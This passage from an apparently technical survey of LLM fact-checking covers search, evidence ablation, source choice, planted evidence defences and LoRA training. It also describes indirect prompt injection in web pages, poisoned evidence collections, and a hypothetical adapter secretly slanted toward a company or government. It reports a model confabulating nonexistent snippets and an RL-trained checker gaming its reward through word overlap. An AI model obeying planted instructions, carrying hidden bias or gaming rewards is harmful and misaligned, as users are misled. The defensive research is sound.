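Search reduced the share of claims that GPT-4o left without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share with a wrong verdict from 5% to 13%. Of the verdicts it did give, 16% were wrong with search, compared with 9% from memory.

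Search made GPT-4o much better at judging false claims but worse at judging true ones. About three quarters of the claims were false, so a checker that tends to answer "false" does well on this set. The share of correct verdicts rose from 50% to 71%, but with true and false claims weighted equally, it rose only from 63% to 70%.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. In one case, GPT-4o rejected the claim that the pianist Bruce Liu had played Chopin's first piano concerto in the final of a competition. A search result had mentioned him playing the second.

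More troublingly, GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search found nothing. For a supposed social media post by the basketball player Russell Westbrook, it described what "the provided snippets" showed, although there weren't any. Yao and colleagues suspect that because the prompt announced search results and then listed none, the model may have taken the empty list as a sign that the claim was false. Most of the 74 verdicts were right, but guessing "false" would often be right on this set. Pavlíček and colleagues' validation rule, which cancels any verdict without a supporting passage, would have stopped these guesses.

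Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of claims from local news stories, compared with 39% of claims from national and international ones. In most of these failures, it gave no verdict rather than a wrong one. Local events probably appear less often in training text, and fewer web pages cover them, so search may help least with the claims the model knows least about.

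Yao and colleagues also expected static facts, such as a player's nationality, to be easier than events, such as where a match took place, but their results only partly support this. When GPT-4o answered each question five times with some randomness and the final answer was decided by majority vote, it failed on 20% of static claims and 64% of claims about events. When it answered once with randomness turned off, it failed on 49% and 51%. The gap between local and national news was large in both settings.

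### Recent claims and outdated facts

Most fact-checking tests use old claims, for which good evidence has had time to appear. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) addresses new claims, which are harder to check. Its checker, RealTiCheck, searches the web, has a language model assess each piece of evidence, and accepts a claim if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. The claims were possible misinformation in circulation, not text from a language model, so the results may not carry over fully to generated news.

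When RealTiCheck required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, its precision on supported claims was 0.88, meaning the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" verdicts. Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was highest at a threshold of 25%, where it reached 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 score was 0.87.

These are good results for day-old news, but they cover only the "supported" label and don't show how many unsupported claims RealTiCheck caught. Later evidence could also overturn the fact-checkers' verdicts.

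Arya and colleagues were surprised that a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a tuned threshold. A newsroom can set a high threshold for routine work, where false alarms waste time, and a lower one during an election, when missing a claim does more harm.

Facts also change after a page goes online. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A checker could wrongly accept such a claim after finding a genuine official page that supports it, because the page might be two years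 old or cover only Scotland.

Dated evidence should help with this. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, built a checker that puts its evidence in chronological order. They also used it to look for outdated labels in existing test sets, comparing the new evidence with the old when three language models agreed on a verdict that contradicted the label. They identified 375 such claims across three datasets and removed them from some of their tests. In a sample of 100, human annotators mostly preferred the new evidence.

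One of their examples shows how newer evidence can mislead. The claim, labelled true in the dataset, was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks don't protect the public from the coronavirus. The newer evidence was a 2021 article, according to which officials had discouraged the public from buying masks early in 2020, partly to save supplies, and later reversed this advice. All three models then classified the claim as false. But the claim was about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, and a later reversal can't change that. A checker needs both the date a claim refers to and the date of each source.

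### Evidence or memory

Even when the right passage is available, a checker may ignore it and answer from memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by taking the evidence away. A model received a claim and a set of sentences $S^{0}$, and returned a label together with the sentences $E^{0}$ that it relied on. The experimenters deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all:

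$$S^{r+1} = S^{r} \setminus E^{r}$$

Every claim in the test had a definite answer in the original text. Once the relevant sentences are gone, a checker that follows its evidence should switch to "not enough information". Deng and colleagues kept scoring the answers against the original label, so here a falling score is a good sign. If $a_r$ is the accuracy after $r$ deletions, the share of the original accuracy that survives is

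$$g_r = \frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

The table gives the results on FEVER, the dataset of claims about Wikipedia.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share surviving the first deletion | Share surviving the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
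| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence provided, but their results support a weaker claim. Only Llama kept more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion, and some of that accuracy may not have come from memory. As they acknowledge, if two sentences support a claim and the model cites only one, the other is still available in the next round. By the fourth round, Gemini and Qwen had almost stopped giving definite verdicts.

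The 22% and 32% that survived for GPT-4o-mini and Llama are harder to explain without assuming that the models relied on memory. Both have probably seen much of Wikipedia in training. They are less likely to remember the claims in SciFact, which come from scientific papers, and only 1% and 7% survived there.

The fifth row is the most important for anyone training a checker. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA in the usual way, on claims paired with their evidence. Its accuracy rose by 13 points, but it almost stopped reacting when the evidence was removed. The model may have been relying on memory, or it may have stopped using the label "not enough information" because the training data left out all claims with that label. Either way, such a checker gives a confident verdict whether or not its search found anything.

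Their remedy, REAL, also uses LoRA but shows the model each claim $c$ twice. The first time, the model sees the full text $S$ and learns the correct label $l^*$ and the supporting sentences $E^*$. The second time, those sentences are missing, and the model learns to answer "not enough information" (NEI) and cite nothing. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*)$$

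This works only if $E^*$ includes every sentence that settles the claim. Otherwise the model learns to output "not enough information" when there is enough. Dataset annotators often stop once they have found sufficient evidence, so Deng and colleagues had three other language models look for more and kept the sentences that a majority picked.

The REAL model kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy on FEVER and reacted to missing evidence almost every time. On three datasets it hadn't trained on, it kept only 4–8% of its accuracy after the first deletion. On one of them, a set of claims about the climate, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. That comparison may be a little unfair to REAL, because the test included no claims for which "not enough information" was correct and so didn't penalise overconfidence.

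Following the evidence this closely could also be a weakness, because it makes the checker more dependent on the reliability of its sources. Deng and colleagues removed evidence but did not replace it with false evidence. A checker that ignores its memory would accept the toaster hoax if it were given the old Wikipedia article.

### Choosing better sources

Better sources can make a large difference. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims on the site's six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models working from memory had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Versions built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average.

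Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o, but the Gemini models with search did worse than those without it. One of the Gemini models with search cited a web address in only 14 of about 6,100 answers, and the other never cited one. Having a search tool therefore doesn't mean a model will use it well.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles from a database. GPT-4o reached 0.90, and scores rose by an average of 233%. They conclude that the main limit on these models is access to the right information rather than reasoning. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results for 98% of the claims, so the models could often copy the answer. The experiment shows that a checker can do well on claims a professional has already checked, but not how the models would handle equally good evidence without a verdict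 attached.

A published fact check doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will answer correctly. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about that material.

For new claims, a developer has to rank or filter sources instead. When Arya and colleagues restricted RealTiCheck to mainstream news, its macro-F1 on existing test sets improved by 5.9%. Removing irrelevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Filtering by relevance helped more than filtering by type of outlet, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that irrelevant results caused most of the wrong verdicts.

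Professional fact-checkers also prefer primary sources, such as an original speech or an official record, to news reports about them. Eldifrawi and colleagues built this preference into CAAFC by having a model list the most authoritative sources for a claim before searching. Removing this step did not significantly change accuracy or F1, but they kept it, arguing that it makes the evidence more reliable and easier to reproduce. It may well help readers who want to follow the links.

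A primary source can also have a stake in the claim being checked. Eldifrawi and colleagues discuss Donald Trump's 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. News outlets such as CNN reported that this was false, while spending records on WhiteHouse.gov seemed to support it. The paper presents this as a case where primary sources avoid media bias. But Trump's own administration ran WhiteHouse.gov in 2025, so the checker would have relied on one side's selection and description of the records.

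The choice of sources can be a problem even when an answer is accurate. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. About 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failing answers failed only on bias or sources. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with search mostly cited highly rated sources, and that these sources leaned left. They couldn't tell whether the search system caused this or it reflected which outlets publish reliable material on such claims. A checker that some readers consider partisan may not persuade them even when it is right.

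### Planted evidence

Some false pages are published to mislead chatbots. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, documented Russian propaganda networks that systematically target AI models. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, chatbots repeated between 10% (Claude) and 57% (Inflection's chatbot) of the false claims. Perplexity, which is built around search, repeated 47%, up from none a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 on ten false claims in the news repeated them more than 28% of the time.

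Chatbots did better in a later test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. Huo reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The tests used few questions, and the questions differed between tests, so they can't establish a trend, but they suggest that current chatbots often recognise state propaganda that their searches turn up.

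To measure the damage from planted evidence, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added false but fluent sentences to the evidence collections of two datasets of real-world claims. The false sentences were 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, yet they made up as much as 35% of the retrieved evidence. A small classifier trained on this evidence lost up to 15% of its F1 score on the three-label dataset and up to 47% on the six-label one. These maximum figures come from single runs, though repeated runs on the six-label dataset also showed F1 losses of about half.

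Qazi and colleagues planted the false sentences only in the classifier's training evidence. During testing, the classifier searched a clean collection. The experiment therefore measures how learning from contaminated evidence affects a checker, but not how a sound checker responds when it finds a false page. On how a sound checker responds, they cite an earlier study of question answering rather than fact-checking, in which five planted passages per question were enough to make GPT-4 give the attacker's chosen answer in 90–99% of attempts.

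They also compared three defences, all of which filter the retrieved sentences before the classifier reads them. Their own filter, GLAD, compares the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim with one another. It assumes that genuine evidence on one claim will have a similar meaning and vocabulary, so it drops the ten sentences that fit in least. The recovery rate is the share of the lost F1 that a defence wins back:

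$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F1_{\text{defended}} - F1_{\text{contaminated}}}{F1_{\text{clean}} - F1_{\text{contaminated}}}$$

On the six-label dataset with one of the two search models, F1 fell from 0.271 to 0.140. GLAD raised it to 0.236, recovering 73% of the loss. The table gives the range across both search models for that dataset.

| Defence | False sentences removed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
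| TrustRAG | 54–55% | 47–70% |
| RAGDefender | 35–38% | 3–8% |
| GLAD | 70–72% | 73–80% |

RAGDefender's developers had reported 94% detection, but on cruder planted text. Its poor result here suggests that a defence tested only on the attacks its developers had in mind may fail against others. The same could be true of GLAD, because Qazi and colleagues generated all the false sentences with one model and simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the filter. They say the most pressing next step is to test GLAD against an attacker who does know about it. On clean collections, GLAD had little effect, changing F1 by no more than 0.012.

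On the three-label dataset, contamination lowered the average F1 by only about 0.04, which is close to the variation between runs, so the recovery rates there mean little.

GLAD is a form of cross-checking that depends on most of the retrieved sentences being genuine. In the toaster hoax, it might have removed the correction as the odd one out.

### Hidden instructions and untrusted adapters

A web page can also contain text aimed at the language model that processes it, such as an instruction to approve a claim. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Qazi and colleagues tested a classifier that can only choose a label, and they did not include such instructions in their experiment. They expect checkers built from large language models to differ in two ways. These models can compare passages and might detect a false one, but they are also trained to follow instructions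 and might follow one in a page. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger. Source filters reduce the risk only as far as they exclude such pages.

Tampering can also affect the checker itself. A developer who doesn't want to train a model can download a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights, from someone else. The publisher's choice of training data then influences the verdicts, and nobody can work out how by looking at the weights. A dishonest publisher could offer an adapter that judges most claims well but favours one company or government. An accuracy test on general claims would be unlikely to reveal this bias.

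Deng and colleagues showed that this kind of hidden change can happen without bad intent. Ordinary fine-tuning made their model more accurate but nearly insensitive to missing evidence, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Qazi and colleagues cite T-Miner, a 2021 tool that detected 98.75% of cases of tampering in text classifiers, but it looks for specific words or phrases that trigger the bad behaviour. A general slant on one topic has no such trigger. Because an adapter can be detached, a developer can run the same claims with and without it and examine the verdicts that differ. The developer can also delete the cited evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Both checks are easy to run, but they can find a fault only on topics that the developer thinks to test. It is safer to use an adapter whose publisher also releases the training data, or to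 train a new one.

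## Training a verdict model with low-rank adapters

To train an adapter, a developer needs an existing language model and a set of examples. Each example pairs an input, usually a claim with its evidence, with the output the checker should give. Training adjusts weights so that the correct outputs become more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, while LoRA adds new weights and adjusts only those.

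### The low-rank update

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning replaces $W_0$ with $W_0 + \Delta W$, where the change $\Delta W$ has as many entries as $W_0$. LoRA builds the change from two thin matrices instead:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

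$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, while $W_0$ stays frozen. The developer chooses the rank $r$, which ranges from 8 to 64 in the checkers described below, and a fixed number $\alpha$ that controls the strength of the update.

A small example with rank 1 shows both the saving and its price:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\6&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

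Six trained numbers produce an update with nine entries, but every row of the update is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). A rank-$r$ update is a sum of $r$ matrices of this kind. LoRA therefore works well only if a few such matrices are enough to teach the model its new task.

The saving is much greater for matrices of realistic size. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. At rank 64 it trains 524,288, about 3% of the original. In general, LoRA trains $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$.

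LoRA reduces the memory that training needs. AdamW, a common training method, stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it adjusts, and with LoRA it adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Training still uses the frozen weights in every calculation, so LoRA saves less time than memory.

Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the adapter. If both matrices started at zero, neither could change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. With only $B$ at zero, the first step changes $B$, and $A$ can change from the second step on.

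Dividing by $r$ stops the update from growing just because it sums more patterns, but it may overcorrect. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, cite evidence that the adapter's gradients shrink as the rank rises, so extra rank brings no benefit. They divide by $\sqrt{r}$ instead. With $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 64$, this multiplies the update by 16 rather than 4.

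### Four-bit loading and shared base models

The frozen weights still have to fit in memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels and stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. It converts the weights back to a more precise format whenever it calculates with them.

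Ordinary fine-tuning would work badly on weights stored this way. A single training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between two levels, so rounding would erase the change. LoRA avoids this problem because it leaves the rounded weights fixed and trains only $A$ and $B$, which keep their higher precision. Researchers call this combination QLoRA. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) used it in *Entailed Opinion Matters* to train models with 7 and 8 billion weights to check claims in many languages and claims that come with images.

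After training, a developer can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, and the checker then runs as fast as the original model. If the developer keeps the adapter separate instead, several adapters can share one copy of the base model. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five adapters that IBM released for its 8-billion-weight Granite 3.2 model. The adapters rewrite questions to make sense alone, decide whether the retrieved passages can answer a question, check answers for hallucinations, add citations, and estimate how certain the model should be of its own answers. At 16 bits per weight, five fully fine-tuned copies of the model would take up 80 gigabytes, whereas one shared copy takes up 16, plus a little for the adapters.

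An adapter can make a small model better than a much larger one at a narrow task. Danilevsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to write answers with citations, then removed the citations and had the adapter add its own. On four sets of long documents, the adapter's citations had F1 scores of 62 to 75, compared with 26 to 62 for Llama's. On a benchmark with short passages, the two were about equal. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) report that Granite models with 3 billion weights and adapters also recognised ambiguous questions more accurately than larger prompted models.

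Adapters that share a base model can still contradict one another. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that one adapter might classify a question as unanswerable while another finds plenty of citations for the answer. They tested the question-rewriting and answerability adapters together, using a score out of 100 that rewards faithful answers and justified refusals. The system scored 50 with neither adapter, 57 with either one alone, and 61 with both, so the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

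### IBM's hallucination-detection adapter

The hallucination detector checks groundedness. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a passage with the densities of Jupiter and Saturn, and the chatbot makes the same mistake as in the earlier example:

> Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre. It is less dense than Saturn.

A helper program splits the answer into sentences and numbers them from 0. The model then receives the conversation, the passage, and an instruction to give a faithfulness range for each numbered sentence. The ranges run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a high value means the passage supports the sentence well. The correct output here would be a range near 1 for sentence 0 and near 0 for sentence 1. The adapter can also return "unanswerable" for a sentence that says the documents don't answer the question, and "NA" when it can't judge a sentence, for example because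 the sentence is too short.

This is simpler than the claim-splitting pipelines described earlier. The model sees the whole conversation, so nobody has to replace "it" with "Jupiter" first. But a sentence with one true claim and one false claim gets a single range, and the reader has to work out which part is wrong.

To make the training data, Danilevsky and colleagues generated conversations based on public document collections. They labelled the answers with an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another. They then trained a rank-8 adapter on 90% of the data and kept the rest for validation. Automatic labelling takes little human effort, but the adapter may learn the entailment model's mistakes.

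The adapter was tested on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of model answers with labelled hallucinations. An answer was flagged if at least one of its sentences scored below 0.1. The adapter caught 77.4% of the hallucinated answers, and 67.6% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated, for an F1 of 72.2. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B reached an F1 of 68.2. GPT-4-turbo, given only a prompt, caught 90.6% of the hallucinated answers, but two thirds of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated.

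The 0.1 threshold for hallucination is low, so a sentence that scores 0.2 passes. A low threshold makes sense because a single low-scoring sentence flags the whole answer, and a higher threshold would produce many false alarms on long answers. Checking individual sentences would probably require a different threshold.

The four-point lead over Llama-2-13B could come from the adapter, the newer base model, or both. The baselines are old because Danilevsky and colleagues copied all the scores from the RAGTruth paper, and Llama 2 itself dates from 2023. They didn't report how Granite performs on this test without the adapter.

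### MiniCheck, ThinknCheck and the value of rationales

IBM's detector and the original MiniCheck return only a score. *MiniCheck* relied on specially designed training data rather than written reasoning. GPT-4 followed a fixed procedure to generate realistic but difficult factual errors, which were meant to teach the small model to check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that merges existing datasets of claims and documents. A later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion weights has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on this benchmark.

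In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a much smaller model to write a short rationale before its verdict. For the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, a good rationale would state both densities, compare them, and conclude that the document doesn't support the claim. FacTool failed at this comparison in 2023.

Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a rationale and a verdict for each of the 30,400 examples in LLM-AggreFact's development set, and kept the 24,100 examples where the verdict matched the dataset's label. This filter removes rationales that lead to the wrong answer, but probably also many of the hardest examples. They then trained a rank-64 adapter on Gemma3, a model with 1 billion weights, which they loaded in 4 bits. The base model's weights take up about half a gigabyte, compared with 14 gigabytes for the larger MiniCheck at 16 bits.

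| Model | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| Gemma3 1B, untrained | 55.7% |
| Gemma3 1B, untrained, told to reason first | 51.4% |
| Gemma3 1B, trained on verdicts only | 57.5% |
| ThinknCheck, trained on rationales and verdicts | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 75.9% |

Rationales appear to add 20 points in the table, since the model trained only on verdicts reached 57.5%. That figure is suspiciously low, because the original MiniCheck, a smaller model that also gave no rationale, reached 74.7% on the benchmark. A model of this size can learn to judge claims without writing out its reasoning, so something else may have gone wrong with the verdict-only version.

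Unbalanced training data might explain the verdict-only version's result. In a separate experiment, Rao and colleagues gave the rarer label more weight. If they set the weights in inverse proportion to label frequency, as is usual, about 79% of the training claims were supported. A model can do well on such data by answering "supported" nearly every time, which would leave its balanced accuracy near 50%. The verdict-only version also used the full version's training settings, which may not suit a model that outputs a single word.

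Alderete and colleagues give a more believable estimate of what explanations add, though for a different task. They trained models to classify users' prompts as safe or unsafe, and repeated each training run with up to 15 random seeds. Training a LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised its balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help, so the gain came from what the reasons said and not just from the extra training text.

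A reason that comes after the verdict can't influence it, so the 4-point gain must come entirely from better training. In ThinknCheck the rationale comes first, so it could both improve the training and let the model work through the evidence before it answers. Rao and colleagues' verdict-only version removed both benefits at once, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. If explanations help only during training, a checker can stop after writing the verdict, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. If the model needs to reason first, it has to generate the rationale every time.

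Rao and colleagues sorted the test examples into ten groups by rationale length and found that accuracy was highest in the middle groups. The model accepted too many claims when rationales were very short and rejected too many when they were very long. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that length causes the errors, because difficult claims tend to need longer reasoning.

### Was ThinknCheck really better than MiniCheck?

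ThinknCheck beats the larger MiniCheck by only 0.7 points, and the difference in training data favours ThinknCheck. It was trained on the benchmark's development set, which comes from the same source datasets as the test set. It could therefore learn how claims in those datasets are worded and how their annotators separated supported claims from unsupported ones. MiniCheck's developers created their training data separately and used the benchmark for evaluation.

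Rao and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant, based on 10,000 random resamplings of the test claims. Resampling accounts for chance in the choice of test claims but not for chance differences between training runs. When Alderete and colleagues trained the same LoRA model repeatedly with different seeds, its scores typically varied by one to two points, so a second training run of ThinknCheck might well have scored below MiniCheck.

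Rao and colleagues also ran a fairer test on new material, the scientific claims in SciFact. ThinknCheck scored 64.7%, MiniCheck 50.0% and the verdict-only model 21.7%. They conclude that reasoning helps a checker generalise, but MiniCheck's 50.0% is no better than chance, and the verdict-only model's 21.7% is far below it. If the verdict-only model gave a valid verdict each time, reversing all its verdicts would score 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck.

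A score of 21.7% suggests a technical fault, such as swapped labels or a program that couldn't read the model's output and counted it as wrong. MiniCheck's score is also hard to trust. Deng and colleagues found that even an untrained Llama model with 8 billion weights chose the right label for 83% of SciFact claims. Their test was easier because it left out claims without enough evidence, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Until someone repeats the SciFact test, it isn't good evidence for rationales or against MiniCheck.

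ThinknCheck shows that a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop can match much larger ones at judging claims that resemble its training data. But ThinknCheck can't do arithmetic reliably. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half of them correct, and ThinknCheck was right on 52.2% of them. Adding 398 of these claims and 614 scientific ones to the training data produced a version that scored 61.0%. Rao and colleagues also suggest adding a calculator, which would be a better remedy.

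### Reinforcement learning and the word-overlap shortcut

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. The model wrote five answers per claim, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Each answer earned a small reward for using the right format and a larger one for giving the right verdict. The reward did not depend on whether the rationale made sense.

Applied to the untrained model, this method reached only 52.6%, which is lower than the model scored without training. It reached 74.2%, about 4 points below ThinknCheck, when it started from a model already trained on the rationales. The run was short, at 400 steps, and Rao and colleagues caution that a longer run or a better reward might give a different result.

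The outputs revealed that the model had learned a shortcut. It often answered "supported" when the claim reused words from the document, whether or not the document supported the claim. For example, if the document contains "Alan MacMasters did not invent the electric toaster" and the claim is "Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster", the shortcut gives the wrong answer because nearly every word in the claim also appears in the document.

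The shortcut earns reward in training because supported claims often repeat the wording of their source. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a model that reads carefully and one that counts matching words get the same reward whenever they give the same answer. The mistake became more common after reinforcement learning, though ThinknCheck made the same kind of mistake without it, especially when its rationales were short.

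A developer can test for this shortcut with pairs of claims that share almost all their words but should get opposite verdicts. Changing a date, swapping two names or adding "not" is usually enough to make such a pair. A checker that gives both claims in a pair the same verdict is probably matching words.

### Combining LoRA with search

All the models so far received their evidence with the claim. FactLLaMA, which Cheung and Lam introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to combine LoRA with search. It retrieved evidence from the web for each claim and used LoRA to train a Llama model on the claims and evidence together.

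According to Kumar and colleagues, FactLLaMA had a macro-F1 of 0.55 on RAWFC, which has three labels, and 0.30 on LIAR-RAW, which has six. HiSS, a system from the same year that also searched for evidence but relied on prompting, scored 0.53 and 0.37. Training with LoRA therefore gave no clear advantage over a good prompt.

Kumar and colleagues then measured the effect of LoRA more directly by giving five newer models the evidence that came with each dataset, first with only a prompt and then after LoRA training. The range of scores rose from 0.40–0.59 to 0.54–0.66 on RAWFC and from 0.19–0.22 to 0.23–0.30 on LIAR-RAW. Training helped in nearly every case, but the models were still poor at choosing among LIAR-RAW's six degrees of truth.

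A good validation score can be very misleading, as one task in the 2025 CheckThat! competition shows. The task was to label claims about numbers and dates as true, false or conflicting. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with a rank-8 adapter to the same model working from a prompt. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Model and evidence | Validation | Test |
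|---|---|---|
| Prompted, full document | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Prompted, three best sentences | 0.44–0.45 | 0.40–0.41 |
| LoRA, full document | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| LoRA, three best sentences | 0.64–0.66 | 0.43 |

The adapter with full documents looked nearly perfect in validation. On the test set it was barely better than the untrained model.

Anik and colleagues suggest that the adapter overfitted, learning details of their data that didn't hold elsewhere, or that the test evidence was different. The untrained model's scores support the second explanation. That model never saw the training data, so it can't have overfitted, but its score with full documents also dropped, from 0.61 to 0.40. The full documents in the validation set must have been easier to use than those in the test set. Some of them may have come from fact-checking articles and revealed the verdict. If so, the adapter may have learned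 to rely on it.

The winning team, Le, Badache and colleagues (2025), avoided a drop of this size. In *LIS at CheckThat! 2025*, they used one language model to generate questions about each claim. They combined each question with the claim, searched 426,741 English passages, and kept the best match. A second model, Mistral Small with 24 billion weights and a rank-64 adapter, took the claim, three questions and their passages as input and predicted a label. Its macro-F1 on English claims was 0.613 on the development set and 0.595 on the test set.

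Le and colleagues used the same search method for the training, development and test claims. Their adapter therefore trained on the kind of evidence it later judged, which probably explains much of its stability. Its score still fell from 0.57 to 0.50 in Spanish, which had only 1,506 training claims. In Arabic it stayed at 0.96, but the Arabic claims had only two possible labels.

An adapter that stays accurate on new data may still become worse at using evidence. Deng and colleagues also tested their ordinary LoRA-tuned Llama, trained only on FEVER, on claims about science, the climate and COVID-19. They counted how often the model chose the right label, and how often it also cited at least one sentence that annotators had marked as evidence.

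| Test set | Right label, untrained | Right label, LoRA | Right label and evidence, untrained | Right label and evidence, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83% | 96% | 76% | 94% |
| SciFact | 83% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69% | 84% | 63% | 62% |
| Check-COVID | 83% | 88% | 72% | 67% |

On all three new subjects, the adapter improved the labels but made the citations less reliable. It more often paired a correct verdict with a cited sentence that didn't justify it.

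The model probably learned to cite too few sentences because FEVER's evidence lists are incomplete. When Deng and colleagues trained on their fuller lists instead, without changing LoRA itself, the share of SciFact claims with both the right label and the right evidence rose from 69% to 86%.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but it could also be less accurate, since it limits the changes training can make to each matrix. The verification studies don't show whether it is, because the systems they compare use different models as well as different training methods.

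Their results also conflict on whether Llama with LoRA outperforms a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model. In the CheckThat! competition, Anik and colleagues' Llama scored 0.42–0.43 on the test set, compared with 0.34–0.35 for RoBERTa. Kumar and colleagues had a language model sort the evidence for each claim into supporting and refuting sentences and write a short justification for each side. When both models were trained on justifications written by Llama, RoBERTa scored 0.88 on RAWFC and Llama scored only 0.61. Fully fine-tuning Llama would have shown whether LoRA caused the lower score, but Kumar and colleagues didn't have the computing power.

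Another of their results suggests that the training settings were part of the problem. LoRA+, a variant of LoRA, trains $A$ and $B$ at different learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. With the same model and justifications, LoRA+ raised Llama's score on RAWFC from 0.61 to 0.82. It isn't a general solution, since Mistral's score fell from 0.58 to 0.46.

Alderete and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using safe and unsafe prompts. Like fact-checking, their task requires a model to read a text and return a verdict. They used two models with about 400 million weights each and the same training history: an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs a label, and a decoder, which generates text one word at a time. Full fine-tuning trained all 396 million weights, about fifty times as many as LoRA. The table gives balanced accuracy.

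| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, usual learning rates | 82.6% | 84.6% |
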